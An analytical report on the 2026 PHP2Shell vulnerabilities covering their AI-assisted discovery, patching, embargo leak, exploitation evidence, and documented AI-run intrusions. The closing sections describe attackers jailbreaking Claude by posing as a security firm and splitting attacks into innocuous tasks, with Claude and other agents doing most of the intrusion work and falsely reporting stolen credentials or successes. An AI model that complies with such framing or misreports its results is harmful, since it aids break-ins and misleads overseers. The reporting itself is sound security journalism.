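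*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. This is very different from the previous figure, but the two are compatible because a single address can serve thousands of small websites.

The security company Wiz, one of the flaws' discoverers, made a broader claim than W3Techs. Its account, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), claimed in its headline that the flaws affected "70% of the Internet". That is wrong, because much of the internet is not websites. Sites that used PHP were also not all equally easy to attack, since a lot depended on how their servers ran it.

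### Two mistakes in handling memory

To answer a request, a PHP process called a worker reserves memory, fills it with data and releases it when finished. The worker then moves on to the next request. PHP limits how much memory each request may use, so that one page cannot exhaust the server's memory. If a request reaches the limit, PHP stops it with a fatal error. Both flaws came from PHP failing to clean up properly after sudden stops like this.

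The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618. If a request hit the memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave some of its internal data half prepared and later treat it as complete. For example, PHP might reserve space for a record but not fill in every field. The unfilled fields would still contain whatever was in that memory before, and PHP could later read it as real values.

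The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, was a use-after-free. A fatal error at the wrong point left PHP with a reference to memory from a request that had already ended, though PHP had released that memory for reuse. When the same worker handled a later request, it could follow the old reference and read or change unrelated data.

Such mistakes often just crash the worker. They are much more dangerous if an attacker can influence the contents of the misused memory, because PHP may then treat the attacker's data as the internal records that determine which code runs next. Wiz also showed that an attacker could read a worker's memory remotely, much as with Heartbleed. That memory can contain passwords, keys and data from other visitors' requests.

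The most exposed servers ran PHP inside the Apache web server, a setup called mod_php. On these servers, an attacker without a login could trigger the first flaw before any of the website's own code ran, and researchers took control of servers with default settings. Many other servers use PHP-FPM, which runs PHP as a separate group of processes. Researchers could run commands on those too, but only through suitable code in the website. For the second flaw, the reporter demonstrated an attack on a real application running on mod_php.

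*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a severity score of 9.2 for both flaws on version 4 of the usual scale. Log4Shell's 10.0 came from an earlier version, so the scores are not directly comparable. The count of two flaws depends partly on how the bugs are grouped, since Wiz described four exploitable bugs that share the two CVE numbers and said there were other variants. At least one of the four affects nearly every version of PHP since 5.4, released in 2012.

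### The early signs

The idea behind the attack was much older than the AI models. *php2shell* (2026), an account by Calif, the security firm that first reported the flaws, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP remotely through its memory limit. He considered his exploit too dangerous to publish, though two companies later developed private ones. In 2020 someone reported that certain long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report attracted little attention.

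In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years, with funding from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body that supports open source. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem. This is the Foundation's account, and it is probably right, since the Foundation was describing its own developer's work. Calif instead credits the audit itself with the discovery.

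People on the project suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit the problem, but nobody found a way to do it, and other bugs had more obvious consequences. The security team still developed several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing PHP programs, giving attackers a new way to overload servers, or requiring changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept, so work stopped and restarted for months.

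Greig writes that officials "took no action" in 2024. That is not quite fair, because they drafted several fixes, but PHP's users were no better off.

### The August discovery

In 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join its Patch the Planet programme, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Calif chose PHP and began its audit on 30 July. It did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. That scan evidently did not show that the memory-limit problem was exploitable, since the Foundation made the problem its top priority only after hearing from Calif.

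Within days, Calif's researchers, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a point where a sudden stop left PHP open to attack. Calif used it to build an attack on WordPress. Calif then found two more, which led to reliable attacks on mod_php and PHP-FPM.

Calif reported the problem on 11 August. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the firm emailed Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, to ask for an urgent meeting. Calif had a small exploit running in a test environment, and once PHP's security team had seen it, everyone agreed the problem was real.

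OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz reported further attack methods on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. The same-day reports fit Robinson's argument from the summer that when one person finds a flaw with a public model, someone else may be only hours behind. But OpenAI was also paying for Calif's audit, so OpenAI and Calif were probably looking at PHP at the same time for the same reason. That makes the coincidence weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had found the flaw on the same day.

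### What the model did and what people did

OpenAI wrote in the headline of *Patch the Planet*, its announcement on the day of the release, that "agents uncover critical vulnerabilities". Calif gives the model less credit, saying that its researchers used generally available models without special tools and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. They guided the model's search by asking about the kind of bug Esser had found in 2004.

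To build the exploits, Wiz's researchers had to chain several bugs together and adapt each attack to the way a particular application used memory, which took repeated testing and debugging. They used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Wiz tool called Atlas. Tzadik and colleagues say the models let them develop and adapt working exploits for several applications within hours.

| Stage | People | AI models |
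|---|---|---|
| First suspicion, 2024 | A PHP developer noticed the problem | No reported role |
| Search, August 2026 | Calif chose PHP and the type of bug to look for | Helped Calif find the exploitable points |
| Exploits | Researchers at Calif and Wiz directed the work | Helped build, test and adapt the attacks |
| Repair | Maintainers led the work on the fixes | No reported role in designing them |

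The companies have reasons to give different accounts. OpenAI sells the model that Calif used, and Wiz belongs to Google, which sells Gemini. OpenAI funded Calif's audit, so Calif had little reason to play down the model, but a security firm also benefits from stressing its own expertise. The earlier Mythos scan supports Calif's account, because a very capable model had evidently searched the same code without producing this attack.

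By contrast, a third company, Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software images, says it found the problem in one night in October using its own tools, an AI model and a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. However, one of the original researchers had just told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and it is much easier to keep looking when you know there is something to find.

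People had suspected the problem for two years without finding a way to exploit it, but researchers working with a model found one within days. A skilled person might have done so without AI, as Esser had with a related flaw. But Wiz thought the exploits were close to the limit of what human researchers could practically achieve, which helps explain why nobody had demonstrated one earlier.

### The repair

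The same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP, so the developers could not fix it with one extra check, the way OpenSSL had fixed Heartbleed. Dusch said that missing even one place would be a problem. Three core developers spent days and nights on the code while Dusch handled communication, and the Foundation's people eventually worked through weekends.

PHP publishes source code, but most operators install a version that somebody else has built, so Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of the official Docker images all had to prepare their own updates. PHP released fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but because the flaws were so serious, the team helped others adapt the fixes for versions it no longer supported.

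OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the PHP team had no direct contact with. Cloudflare and other firewall companies prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. By the end, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, with the release planned for 22 October. Telling so many companies meant more users would be protected on the first day, but it also made a leak more likely.

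### How the embargo failed

The secret came out in stages over less than a day. The times below come from the Foundation's account, as reported in *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | What became public | What attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers, with a wrong release time and a wrong score of 10.0 | Important PHP fixes were coming |
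| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif's video of its proof of concept | The attack worked on real targets, along with some further details |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard's images containing the fix | The fix in compiled form |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The official release | The fix's source code and PHP's description of the flaws |

Hacker News forum user petecooper was one of the people who posted the CVE numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes their apology. They had wanted to warn others that the next PHP update was urgent, and a contact had told them there was no embargo.

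The Foundation responded by moving the release forward a day, to 21 October. It did not publish the fix immediately, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it.

Calif published its video by mistake and soon deleted it, but copies were already circulating. The Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. The Foundation checked several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked. Dusch later said that several he had checked worked only against a modified copy of PHP's environment.

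### Was Chainguard right to publish early?

Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, decided on Tuesday night to publish the fixed images without waiting for the official release. Anyone could download them, not just Chainguard's customers.

Lorenc gave three reasons: Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much about the coming fix was already public, and he said other security companies in the disclosure group had confirmed attacks. He argued that the rules of coordinated disclosure allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks. He also praised PHP's maintainers and apologised for adding to their stress.

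Nils Adermann, the board member who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that nobody had confirmed any exploits. Companies had reported only probes and attempted attacks on servers. In the statement, the Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of work by many parties. Attackers could compare Chainguard's compiled fix with the old version while most PHP users still had no fix to install.

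They also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone. Lorenc says he immediately notified the group, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team. Both could be right if Lorenc told other companies in the group but not PHP's maintainers, but neither has said exactly who was told what, or when.

Barnes, who runs a PHP news site, sides with the Foundation because attackers probe servers all the time, and no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. That seems to answer Lorenc's third reason, but his first is harder to dismiss. Chainguard had found the flaw after a hint that something was wrong in PHP, and by Tuesday afternoon the leaked CVE numbers had given everyone a similar hint, so an attacker with a good model might have found the flaw that night.

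Even so, this was a better argument for releasing everyone's fix earlier than for letting one company go first. Chainguard's images protected the people who installed them about six hours before the official release, but also made it easier to develop an exploit to use against everyone else. According to Adermann, nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the official release, so the early images neither caused nor prevented any known harm in those six hours.

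### Why the Foundation blamed its own decisions

The Foundation called the delay since 2024 "a structural failure" and blamed both how the security team made decisions and the team's lack of resources. The same post asks companies for support, so the Foundation had a reason to blame a lack of money alone.

The team already had several possible fixes, each with a definite drawback. More money could have paid for more developers who understood the core of PHP, but the team would still have had to decide which drawback to accept. The benefit of any fix was uncertain because nobody knew whether the problem was exploitable, and under a consensus rule, any serious objection could keep the argument going.

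Calif's exploit settled that argument by showing that doing nothing was worse than any of the fixes. The maintainers then took ten weeks to finish a repair that had stalled for much of the previous two years. Extra resources also helped. The Foundation had set up a security team in May and hired more help in July, so it had more people available in August than in 2024. It says several people could not have worked on the problem full-time without its funding.

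The flood of AI-written reports cannot explain why the delay began, since the fix had stalled before curl and Linux saw their surges in 2026. A small team with too many responsibilities postponed a difficult decision until somebody proved it was urgent. PHP2Shell therefore supports Robinson's premise about overstretched maintainers, but less directly than he described.

PHP's security team has since begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide. The Foundation also says its leaders would now hear much sooner if the fix for a serious flaw stalled.

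### How many people does the Foundation pay?

News reports seem to disagree about how many people work full-time for the Foundation. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* cites a Reuters interview in which Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, said she was its only full-time staff member. She works with 14 contractors, "mostly part-time". But Barnes reports that the three core developers who worked on the fix are paid by the Foundation to work full-time.

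Barron was probably counting only employees, and the three developers are probably contractors. The Foundation describes the developer who noticed the problem in 2024 as "contracted", and "mostly part-time" is consistent with a few contractors working full-time. If this is right, the Foundation pays about 15 people, at least four of them full-time, and Barron is its only employee.

That is more than the headline figure of one employee, but still very few for a language that so many websites need. Some people who work on PHP's security don't depend on the Foundation for a living. Dusch, for example, also works for the software company Tideways.

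### The fixes after the fix

On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, PHP announced a third flaw, CVE-2026-115560, that could also let attackers run code. It affects only sites with an unusual combination of settings and application code. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Barron did not expect anyone to use that combination.

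The PHP project left the fix for its next routine release and advised operators to switch off a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. It had already suggested this as a temporary defence against one of the first two flaws, so operators who had followed that advice had nothing more to do. A second emergency release would have made more work for every distributor, which was hard to justify for such a rare setup.

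The flaws PHP fixed in November were more serious. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP had fixed seven critical flaws that could let attackers run code. One of them existed because October's patch for PHP2Shell was incomplete, although Tzadik and colleagues had written that it removed every variant of the problem. Operators who had rushed to install that patch had to update again within a month.

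## How much harm did PHP2Shell do, and was the alarm justified?

PHP2Shell did little confirmed damage for a flaw in such widely used software. By the end of October, researchers had linked it to break-ins on about two dozen machines, nearly all of them firewalls from one company. Many early reports made the damage look worse because they mixed up break-ins at real organisations with attempted attacks, successful attacks on decoy servers, and sites that restricted access as a precaution.

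### Precautionary shutdowns

*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites. After the early leaks, many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before operators could update. An attacker has to send requests to a site to exploit the flaws, so limiting access gave operators time to install the fix.

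Readers lost access because operators took the warnings seriously and feared an attack, not because one had succeeded. These restrictions still belong in any account of the emergency's scale, since much of Log4Shell's cost also came from the response.

### Attempted attacks

On 17 October, four days before the fix came out, one of Amazon Web Services' honeypots (decoy servers that attract and record attacks) received what AWS considers an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. According to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026), the request came through a commercial anonymity service. AWS does not know how the sender learned about the flaws, or whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

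Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. A more innocent possibility is that someone at a vendor under the embargo was testing an exploit.

AWS's finding partly supports Chainguard's claim that attacks were already under way when it published the fix early, though nobody has shown that any of them succeeded.

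AWS saw more attempts in the hours before the release, and they varied enough that it suspected more than one attacker. New exploits appeared within hours of the release, and attackers tried them on the honeypots almost immediately. AWS then described the flaws as "being broadly exploited in the wild". Its evidence was attempts on decoys, so the phrase misleads readers who take "exploited" to mean that attackers were getting into real servers.

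Several other organisations published counts. Cloudflare and the WordPress firewall Wordfence reported attacks on real sites. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) describe attacks on decoys.

| Observer | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | To late 21 October | Millions | None confirmed by 22 October |
| Wordfence | To 22 October | More than 74,000 | None confirmed |
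| OffSeq | 20–22 October | From nine addresses | Its decoys could not record any |
| GreyNoise | 21–28 October | 209,276, from 414 addresses | Two, on its own decoys |

Cloudflare's count rose from thousands in the ten hours before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. But a single person can send many requests. GreyNoise's figures work out to about 500 attempts per address, and one address sent 269 requests to OffSeq's decoys.

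Many of those attempting the exploit were probably ordinary criminals. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) describes attempts to add servers to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that criminals use to overwhelm websites with traffic. These groups try most new flaws on as many machines as they can reach, whether or not the exploit works well.

OffSeq dates the first attempt on its decoys to about 16 hours before the fix, two hours after Calif accidentally published its video. OffSeq is less sure about these early requests because they lacked a distinctive field found in the clearer attacks. The first requests with that field arrived more than two hours after the official release, so OffSeq's evidence of attacks before the fix is weaker than its headline figure suggests.

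A report on suspected North Korean activity also described preparation for attacks rather than break-ins. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) cites the security company CYFIRMA, which saw 21 hijacked machines slowly probing 216 selected servers, including those of governments, banks and airports. CYFIRMA attributed the probing with moderate confidence to someone connected with Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

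### Successful attacks on decoys

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had taken over a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers by 26 October. A successful attack on a decoy like this harms nobody, but it shows that an attacker has a working exploit.

That day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added both flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 29 October to install the fix.

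GreyNoise first saw a successful PHP2Shell attack on 28 October, a week after the release. An intruder using a single IP address belonging to a German hosting company broke into GreyNoise's decoys twice in an hour and a half. Each time, the intruder made the decoy contact the intruder's own machine, presumably to check that the exploit had worked.

A day later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, gave GreyNoise's total as at least six successes. The count may have risen overnight. GreyNoise counts a success only when one of its own vulnerable decoys runs an attacker's commands, but Greig's article mentions these successes alongside a report of real break-ins, so readers could easily mistake them for six victims.

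### Two retracted reports

Two well-known security companies reported successful attacks and then withdrew all or part of their claims. The first was Sophos, which said in a correction on 22 October that it had seen only a "small number of failed exploitation attempts".

The second was Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which had reported that attackers used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency and reached password data and login secrets within two hours. It later said it could not confirm how they got in. The agency ran a vulnerable PHP application, and the researchers had assumed the attackers used the new flaws.

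Unit 42 retracted the link to PHP2Shell but not its report that someone broke into the agency, so the agency does not belong in a count of PHP2Shell's victims. Unit 42 had also seen signs that an AI agent ran the commands after the break-in, such as labels that would make the output easy for a model to read.

This mistake was easy to make. Attackers kept using the many other weaknesses of PHP sites during the emergency, including stolen passwords and old plugins. Because there were millions of PHP2Shell attempts, almost any site hacked that week would also have had some in its logs.

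### The firewall attacks

The best evidence of real harm comes from the Israeli-founded company Dream. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes files that the company's researchers found on 25 October, including an attacker's exploit, target lists, logs and about 40 scripts for use after a break-in. According to the logs, the attacker gained full control of 25 machines in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

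The machines ran a large vendor's firewall software, which Dream did not name. Firewalls filter the traffic entering an organisation's network, and administrators often manage them through a web page. On these firewalls that page ran on PHP, and many owners may not have known they were running PHP.

PHP2Shell alone gave the attacker only limited access, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux to take full control. They built their own exploit for this brand of firewall rather than copying a public one, and adapted it to different versions of the firewall's software.

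The attacker also chose targets carefully. An internet search service listed about 19,000 of the firewalls. The attacker narrowed these to about 5,000 and then to 240 in the four countries, and broke into roughly one in ten of the 240, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 firewalls they did nothing except leave a hidden way to return.

The attacker went further in what Dream calls a US government-affiliated environment. Dream mentions three servers there, but Kfir Fleischer, Dream's vice president of cyber research, told Greig there were two. Dream did not specify the affiliation, so the victim could be a contractor rather than an agency. The files show that the attacker took login details and listed the organisation's users and groups. Dream could not establish how far the break-in went, but thought the attacker probably still had access.

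Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reported on 30 October that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls. The confirmation matters because Dream sells the AI security research tool it used in this investigation and gains from a dramatic discovery, whereas Palo Alto Networks had reason to hope that the report was wrong.

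Greig reports 24 compromised firewalls, while Jones and Dream report 25 machines. Jones describes these as "firewall and management servers", so the extra one may be a machine that manages firewalls. Nobody appears to have published a larger total by early December. There were about 25 confirmed break-ins, but fewer victims if some organisations owned several of the machines. The real number of break-ins is almost certainly higher, since Dream found one attacker's files by chance and a careful intruder can go unnoticed for months.

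#### Was it China, and did AI do it?

Fleischer attributed the attack to a Chinese group because of the Chinese text in the files, known Chinese hacking tools, and Chinese AI models. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Anyone can use the Chinese models, and an attacker who wanted to mislead investigators could plant the text and tools.

Marcus Hutchins, a security expert at Expel, independently thought the attack resembled the work of a known Chinese group that targets firewalls and similar devices. Palo Alto Networks also suspected a link to a state, and CISA declined to comment. "Suspected Chinese group" is therefore a fair description, though nothing published shows that the Chinese government ordered the attack.

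The evidence about AI's role is also incomplete. The attacker had installed Claude Code and connected a hacking tool to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream thought the scripts' consistent style and comments suggested that AI had helped write them. But it found no direct evidence that AI had helped write the scripts or had written the exploit, and said the operation did not appear to be fully autonomous.

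The attack clearly involved a flaw that researchers had used AI to make exploitable, and the attacker probably used AI too. No one has proven that AI did a substantial part of the attacker's work, so Jones's calling it an "AI-enabled campaign" is reasonable only if the phrase means that AI helped.

### Why did mass hacking not happen?

Whittaker admits he had expected a wave of mass hacking. He thinks coordinated disclosure probably prevented many break-ins, because large hosting companies received fixes before the public did. He also thinks people were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

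The freelance programmer Lucas Luitjes puts nearly all the weight on that difficulty. In *I want my Wednesday back* (Luitjes, 2026), published two days after the release, he examined the best public exploit he could find. He argued that it would rarely work on a busy website, for two reasons:

- The attack takes several requests, and the same PHP worker has to handle all of them. A popular site has many workers, often on several machines, and visitors' requests constantly get in the way.
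- The attacker has to know exactly which build of PHP the site uses, or try an exploit for each likely one.

Luitjes estimated that an attacker who had to guess might need 50,000 attempts against a single site. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly six days, even if a correct guess always worked the first time. The attempts would also load the site so heavily that its owner would probably notice and block them.

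He called the flaws critical, told people to install the fix as soon as possible and thought that small sites with standard settings and no protection might be easy targets. But he criticized security companies for telling everyone to update within 15 minutes. He also warned that he does not write exploits professionally and that better techniques would probably appear. Dozens of experts similarly told Greig that week that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

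The lack of mass hacking does not by itself show who is right, because both explanations predict it. The Wordfence figures do not help much either, since those sites had a firewall that blocked the attacks. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that no WordPress site was yet known to have been compromised on 30 October, but by then many sites had also installed the fix.

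GreyNoise's decoys are a better test because some were deliberately left vulnerable, so early disclosure to hosting companies could not have protected those. GreyNoise recorded no successes in the first six days and only two by the evening of 28 October, among more than 200,000 attempts. This is not a true success rate, because many of the attempts may have hit decoys that could not be broken into. It still suggests that most attackers did not have a working exploit, which favours Luitjes.

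Luitjes was writing about websites, but his reasoning also fits the firewall attacks. A firewall's management page has few visitors, so other people's requests seldom interfere with an attack. All firewalls with the same software version also have the same build of PHP, which an attacker can study on a private copy. The obstacles he described therefore mostly disappear, and a skilled attacker could break into about one target in ten.

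Disclosure probably still helped, because it gave firewall companies time to write rules that blocked the easiest attacks. Luitjes lists such rules among the obstacles. But Whittaker's statement that the embargo "largely held" is too generous, given how much leaked before the release. The embargo mainly succeeded in keeping the details secret until a fix existed.

### Was the alarm justified?

On 21 October, people had to decide what to do before they could know any of this. Calif and Wiz had built working exploits with AI's help, and it was reasonable to fear that attackers could do the same.

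Updating immediately was the right advice, because the firewall attacks began about two days after the release. An organisation that allowed itself a week to install critical fixes would have been too late. AWS drew the same lesson from its honeypots and argued that companies should measure their patching delay in hours. But firewall owners could not act that quickly on their own, because they needed their vendor to supply an update.

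The warnings that everyone had minutes to act were much less justified. Nobody had shown that an attack could work quickly on large numbers of unfamiliar websites, and the people most familiar with the exploits knew that success depended heavily on each server's setup. Operators who lost a day to these falsely precise warnings may respond more slowly next time.

The precautionary shutdowns are harder to judge. A short interruption does less harm than the theft of users' data, and sites as prominent as Wikipedia and the BBC were likely targets. But Luitjes thought busy sites like these were the hardest to attack. The shutdowns were probably unnecessary for most such sites, though their operators could not have known that at the time.

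### The half that may never be patched

Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix. Nobody can check this forecast for years, but it is plausible. Many old websites have no active owner, other sites run versions of PHP that no longer receive official updates, and some devices contain a copy of PHP that only the manufacturer can replace. The firewalls that Dream described ran PHP 8.0 or 7.4, which PHP's maintainers had stopped supporting.

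Arghire reports that 22.6 million exposed PHP installations might be affected. If half stayed unpatched, that would be more than 11 million, though an attacker could not necessarily exploit all of them. The 22.6 million figure is much higher than VirusTotal's 5.1 million addresses, presumably because the two surveys used different search or counting methods.

The Talos estimate weakens the claim that the response averted mass hacking. If millions of systems never received the fix and attackers still left most of them alone, patching cannot be the main reason mass hacking didn't happen. The estimate also weakens any claim that the danger has passed. The sites least likely to update are often small and neglected, the kind Luitjes considered easiest to attack. They will stay exposed while exploits improve, much as old copies of Log4j have.

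John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expects attackers to use the firewall method on other internet-connected devices, such as industrial equipment, and advises owners to replace any devices that no longer receive updates. A device's owner may never learn that it contains PHP, so such break-ins could continue long after websites have updated.

### "Black October"

Some journalists call the month "Black October", a label that covers PHP2Shell and other flaws found with AI. Irei asks whether the month deserves its reputation or the security industry overreacted. Whittaker recommends an essay by Jason Koebler of 404 Media, a technology news site, on how AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws in old and new software.

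The label usefully describes how October felt to people who had to install the fixes. It is less useful for measuring harm, because flaws in different programs expose different machines and can vary greatly in how hard they are to exploit. The 25 machines in Dream's report were compromised through PHP2Shell combined with a separate Linux flaw, so that count can't be used to estimate the damage from the month's other discoveries.

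## Which break-ins have been carried out with AI?

The firewall attacker whose files Dream found probably used AI, but Dream could not show how much of the work AI did. Most accounts of AI-assisted break-ins have this problem because investigators usually see only what reached the victim's machines, not how the attacker produced it.

### How investigators tell that an attacker used AI

Speed is often the first sign of AI. A person needs time to read a result and decide what to try next, so an intruder who acts every few seconds for hours is probably automated. But ordinary scripts are fast too, as the ChainDrop worm was. Speed is good evidence of AI only if the intruder also adapts, for example by recovering from an error that a script's author could hardly have foreseen.

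Speed can also draw attention to legitimate activity, because many companies now run their own AI agents. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity. That makes real intruders harder to pick out.

Clues in the style of a script, like those in Shai-Hulud, are weak evidence of AI use, and an attacker can avoid them by asking a model to write differently. An AI tool on the attacker's machine is better evidence, but it doesn't show what the attacker used it for.

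Prompts and transcripts are much more informative because they record what an operator asked an AI agent to do and what the agent did. In October 2026, CrowdStrike obtained some from a machine that had intermittently exposed its files. The machine controlled AI agents for a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies the tools as ARTEX, a program for running hacking agents, and the DeepSeek model. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, describes a person directing a hierarchy of agents that shared information and changed their approach when something blocked them. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read).

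Even transcripts need careful reading. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists more than 200 organisations as targets, but the government victims it lists are the foreign ministries of two, probably three, Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East. A transcript also omits whatever the operator did elsewhere, and an agent may report a success it did not achieve.

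The AI company's logs can be the fullest record, because they cover every request from an account. But they may not show what happened on the victim's network, and the account may belong to someone whose login the attacker stole. Outsiders can rarely inspect the logs, and no AI company has logs if the attacker ran a downloadable model privately.

The people who publish such evidence also have their own interests. For example, a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit that it forgot to install an update.

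### The espionage campaign run through Claude

The evidence for the first well-documented case comes from the AI provider's logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them and stole data. Anthropic did not name the victims or give a total for the losses.

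The operators told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried the passwords it found and sorted stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

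That percentage measures the amount of work, and one decision about which ministry to attack may matter more than a thousand automated scans. Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a secret discovery.

Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the attack's peak, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction matters for attribution because the original rate would have suited a simple scanning program better than a language model.

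Outsiders could not check much of the account because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. It is also odd that a Chinese state group would use an American service that could watch it when it could have run a Chinese model itself, though perhaps Claude was enough better to be worth the risk. Anthropic had some interest in making its model look powerful, but it was also admitting that spies had used its product for real break-ins, and it had the logs. The broad account is therefore credible, but the 80–90% figure is one company's estimate.

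### Three break-ins through Apereo CAS

Apereo CAS (Central Authentication Service) is open-source software that lets people log in once to use many of their organisation's applications. CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that, between 4 and 9 October 2026, a single attacker broke into three organisations that used CAS. The victims were a US logistics company, a US insurer and a multinational insurer. The attacker probably used the same flaw each time, and did not need a login to exploit it.

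The AI agents worked intensely on one target, paused while the human operator refined the attack, and started again minutes later with a better version. The operator repaired tools that had failed and used stolen data to plan the next steps. By the third victim, the process had become very efficient. In one 74-minute session, the attacker worked out how the company protected its stored passwords, reached the system that manages its Windows accounts, and took passwords and certificate keys.

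CrowdStrike has less evidence here than Anthropic had. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker used a customised version of GLM, a Chinese model. Because GLM can be downloaded, there may be no provider that could confirm this. Some traces suggest that the attacker speaks Turkish, but CrowdStrike did not formally attribute the attacks to anyone. CyberScoop does not mention any financial losses.

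Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's intelligence work, found the human guidance more worrying than full automation would have been, because a skilled operator supplies information that the agents lack. But he thinks AI is largely "just doing what we already know", mostly by attacking weaknesses that organisations could have fixed. He told CyberScoop that "this is not an undefendable situation" if a company maintains its systems well and can see what is happening on them.

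His own company's research complicates this a little. The attacker used tools already on the victims' machines, so security software that looks for known malicious files or addresses was largely ineffective. Defenders had to recognise suspicious behaviour instead, quickly enough to interrupt a 74-minute session, which many organisations can't do at night or at weekends. CrowdStrike also sells the kind of monitoring that Meyers recommends. Regular updating would have stopped this attacker only if a fix for the CAS flaw was available by early October, which CyberScoop's article does not establish.

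### ARTEX and the European Commission

Anyone can now download much of what the spies Anthropic described had to build themselves. ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into tasks for several AI agents, using whichever model its operator connects. A developer released it as open-source software in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have used it since at least August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

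In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. The FBI reports that attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and, in another case, to compromise customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which gave them access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that can set off alarms, but some intruders gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target.

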